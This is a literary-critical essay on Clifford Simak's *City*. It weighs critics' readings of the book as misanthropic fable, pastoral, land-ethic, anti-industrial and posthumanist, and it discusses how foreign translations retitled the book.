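"Paradise" is the hardest story for Silverberg's reading to explain. Tyler's decision does more than any other to end human life on Earth, so it should be the prime example of Webster folly, but he makes it because he won't kill an innocent man. If Simak had wanted to show that the species deserved to go, he could have had Tyler shoot Fowler and let the news get out anyway, but he has people lose the Earth when they are behaving better than they ever have.

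Silverberg might answer that a writer can despair of a species and still love many of its members. Jonathan Swift told Alexander Pope in 1725 that he hated "that animal called man" although he heartily loved John, Peter and Thomas. A year later he published *Gulliver's Travels*, in which the narrator ends up among rational horses who have no word for lying and do not want him there. Jenkins's view of people is close to Swift's. In a passage that Pièces et main d'œuvre's Garcia quotes, Jenkins says that men did not deserve the Dogs' worship, but that he loves them anyway because he remembers some of them.

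This kind of misanthropy fits the cycle better than plain dislike would, and it leaves room for the compassion that Silverberg finds on every page. Silverberg doubts that *City* is science fiction, since Simak can't have expected his return to the countryside of about 1823 to come true. He calls it a poetic fantasy about the loss of community. A fantasy can grieve over what people are already doing without predicting that they will fail.

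### Moral fable or divided mind

The critic Thomas Clareson published an essay on Simak, "The Inhabited Universe", in the same year as Simak's foreword. According to Ower, Clareson argues that Simak contrasts men unfavourably with dogs and uses the beast fable as "a perspective from which to make moral judgement". Animals in the fables of Aesop and La Fontaine act out human faults so that the reader can recognise them, whereas on Clareson's reading Simak's animals reveal those faults by not having them.

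Ower thinks this is too simple, and "Aesop" supports his view. The story cuts quickly between a killer from another world, two restless carnivores, a boy with a bow and a worried old robot, which Ower compares to montage in film. Each cut changes the reader's opinion of a character, most of all of Peter and the Dogs. Ower also finds echoes of Disney, whose 1946 *Peter and the Wolf* has a boy hero with the same name.

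Ower goes further and suggests that Simak is close to modern thinkers who hold that all values are relative and that the universe is indifferent to morality. The indifference is easy to accept, since nothing in the cycle rewards goodness for long, but relativism doesn't follow from it. Tyler and the Dogs both treat the rule against killing as absolute, and both lose the Earth because of it. Simak appears to think the rule is right even though it ruins those who keep it, and a relativist would have less reason to admire them.

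### A countryman's book?

Most people who write about Simak call him a pastoral writer. Pastoral began with Greek and Roman poems about shepherds, and it contrasts simple country life with the strain of the city or the court. City people have usually written it for other city people, as Simak did. The Encyclopedia calls him the finest pastoral elegist in science fiction. The critic John Clute, quoted on BookWyrm, describes *City* as told with a "weird pastoral serenity".

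Robert Ewald subtitled his 2006 study *The Pastoral Science Fiction of Clifford D. Simak*, but according to Sýkora he complained that American critics had ignored Simak and "pigeonholed" him as a Midwest pastoralist. He evidently objected to critics who looked no further than the label. His own account of the cycle focuses on guilt over Juwain, the failure of progress and the Dogs' refusal to exterminate, none of which depends on a rural setting.

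The first story, "City", fits the pastoral label worst, because it begins after hydroponics has ruined the farmers. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Short Story Reviews* (2024) attributes its success to its critical stance. Clute calls the story's vision of estates with trout streams, in a world saved by technical fixes, a "dementia" common to science fiction writers at the time, and is glad that Simak soon gets past it. The Encyclopedia says that in Simak's work generally, some superior civilisation almost always has to support his Edens.

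Two later, more ambitious pastoral readings, by Mary Jean DeMarr (1995) and Christopher Cokinos (2014), connect Simak's country writing with Aldo Leopold's "land ethic," according to Sýkora. Leopold, an ecologist who restored a worn-out farm near the Wisconsin River, argued in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) that people should see themselves as ordinary members of a community that includes soils, waters, plants and animals. He held that an action is right if it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of that community, and wrong otherwise. Judging by its title, Cokinos's article is mainly about another Simak novel, *Time and Again*, so it shouldn't be read as a claim about every story in *City*.

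The land ethic seems to suit the Dogs in part, since they have widened their community to take in wolves, rabbits and robins. But Leopold was a lifelong hunter who cared more about the whole community than about each animal in it. In an essay in the *Almanac* he remembers shooting a wolf when he was young, believing that fewer wolves would mean more deer. Later he saw mountains where people had killed off the wolves and the deer had eaten every bush and seedling, then starved. The Dogs make the same mistake more kindly, by feeding the wolves, and Leopold would have told them to close the feeding stations. By "Aesop" Jenkins is worrying about overpopulation.

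Leopold might also have had some sympathy with Jon Webster. The ants' building is going to bury every meadow on Earth, and few things could be worse for the integrity, stability and beauty of the land. Someone who judges actions by what they do to the whole community has a reason to use the poison. The Dogs refuse to kill any individual, whatever happens to the whole, which is closer to the ethics of some animal rights philosophers than to Leopold's.

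### Against the machine

Garcia's essay belongs to a French series, published by a group hostile to industrial technology, that recommends writers to defenders of nature. He reads *City* as a book about power. In his view, technology has destroyed the town as a place where citizens live together, and Adams's museum shows how industrial society preserves the things it has killed. He sees the ants, with their division of labour and obsession with output, as building an industrial prison around the Earth. Garcia compares Jenkins's despair over the bow to the opening of Stanley Kubrick's *2001*, in which an ape-man throws a bone into the air and the film cuts to a spacecraft.

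Garcia concedes that this is too quick, since a bow differs in kind from an army's firepower and historians can show many points at which technical development might have gone another way. He thinks Simak is speaking as a moralist and not as a historian, and he sums up the moral with a line from Albert Camus, that a man is somebody who holds himself back. Garcia applies the line to the refusal to poison the ants, but it describes Tyler Webster even better.

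Jenkins is the obvious difficulty for the reading that machines are the enemy. The noblest character in the book is a manufactured butler, and the peace of the animals depends on robots who staff the feeding stations. Garcia notices the problem and calls Jenkins "more than a machine", which is true but doesn't account for the nameless robots at the feeding stations. Simak distrusted what people did with power, but he doesn't seem to have minded a machine that looked after somebody.

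Garcia also tries to defend Simak against the label "misanthrope", or at least to make it respectable. He asks how a boy from the last of the pioneer country could have avoided misanthropy after living through the Depression, the Second World War, the bomb and Vietnam. He thinks goodness and bitterness go together in people of experience. This is a persuasive defence of Simak's character, but it concedes most of Silverberg's case about the book.

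### Are human beings still the measure?

Sýkora mainly asks whether the stories still treat people as the centre of things, rather than whether Simak liked them. He borrows a distinction between posthuman readings, which look at beings who are other than human or who come after us, and posthumanist readings, which ask whether the line between human and non-human holds up at all. He thinks *City* suits both, because its humans confront Dogs, Lopers, mutants and ants, and the borders between them blur.

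"Desertion" gives him a good example, since Fowler and Towser come out of the converter as equals. "The Simple Way" may be a better one, because the Dogs give up a planet to insects without claiming that dogs, or the humans who taught them, have a greater right to it.

Sýkora concludes that the Dogs go on fulfilling ideals that humans never reached, which is hard to reconcile with his posthumanist reading. If he is right, Simak still judges everyone by human ideals, and the Dogs come out well because they meet those ideals better than people did. Grant's request in "Census" that dogs keep the human dream going is the hardest passage to fit with Sýkora's reading. Bruce Webster, who wanted dogs to have thoughts of their own, fits it much better.

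The Dogs also talk, argue, hold lotteries and tell their pups stories by the fire. They are, in Simak's phrase, "the kind of people" he wanted to live with, and he gave them the habits of a good Wisconsin family. He removes human beings from the centre of the world but replaces them with creatures very like them. Only the ants are thoroughly unlike us, and no one in the stories ever learns what an ant thinks.

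Canavan (2016), in *After Humanity*, takes the opposite approach to the same evidence, asking whether humanistic values can survive "deep time", stretches of time so long that human extinction is certain. In *City* and in Vonnegut's *Galápagos* he finds "submerged humanisms" that contradict the anti-humanism and pessimism on the surface. He also discusses Wells's *The Time Machine* but doesn't say the same of it. Juliette Feyel, who published her comparison of Simak with Houellebecq in the same year, came to nearly the opposite view of Simak.

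Much in *City* supports such a reading. Fowler gives up bliss to return to a duty he has neglected for five years, and Jenkins goes on loving particular people long after he has stopped respecting the species. Even Jon Webster's speech in "Hobbies", which seems the strongest evidence against Canavan, is mixed. Jon says that human thinking is stale and would spoil the Dogs, and no humanist could agree with him. But he then gives up the only worthwhile thing he has ever found so that somebody else can have a future, and his own behaviour is hard to square with his low opinion of human beings.

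"Aesop" is harder to reconcile with this reading. If Jenkins is right about the bow, human kindness is only temporary, and a humanism that rests on it is hardly worth recovering. Canavan's case therefore holds only if Jenkins is wrong, or at least exaggerating in a low moment.

### What the translators put on the cover

The English title, *City*, refers to the first thing that people give up, and it has misled at least one scholar. Sýkora notes that in 1988 Vivian Sobchack wrongly described the book as a set of stories "unified by their location in a city". Only the first story is set in a city, or what is left of one, though "Hobbies" takes place partly in Geneva.

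Foreign publishers mostly gave *City* other titles, and Sýkora, who would have called the book *Desertion*, prefers several of them. The French edition of 1952 is *Demain les chiens*, "Tomorrow the Dogs", which refers to the future heirs but not to the people they replace. The phrase has no verb, so a reader can take it as a promise or a threat. The German title of 1964, *Als es noch Menschen gab*, means "When There Were Still People", and the Czech one of 1970 is almost the same. Both look back on the loss of human beings, in the tone of somebody telling pups a story by the fire. They also imply that humans existed, which the scholars of the Notes can't agree on. An Italian edition of 1976 is called "Endless Years", which leaves that question open.

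The French translation also changes things inside the book. "Huddling Place" becomes "La tanière", an animal's den, which suits Jerome Webster alone in his study but loses the suggestion of the crowd he was pleased to have escaped. The cobblies become *horlas*, after the invisible being that torments the narrator of Guy de Maupassant's story "Le Horla" (1887). Garcia takes this for Simak's tribute to Maupassant, but Simak wrote "cobblies", so the tribute must be the translator's. "The Simple Way" becomes "Un moyen bien simple". A *moyen* is a means of doing something, so the French title loses the English title's double meaning and refers mainly to Jon Webster's bait.
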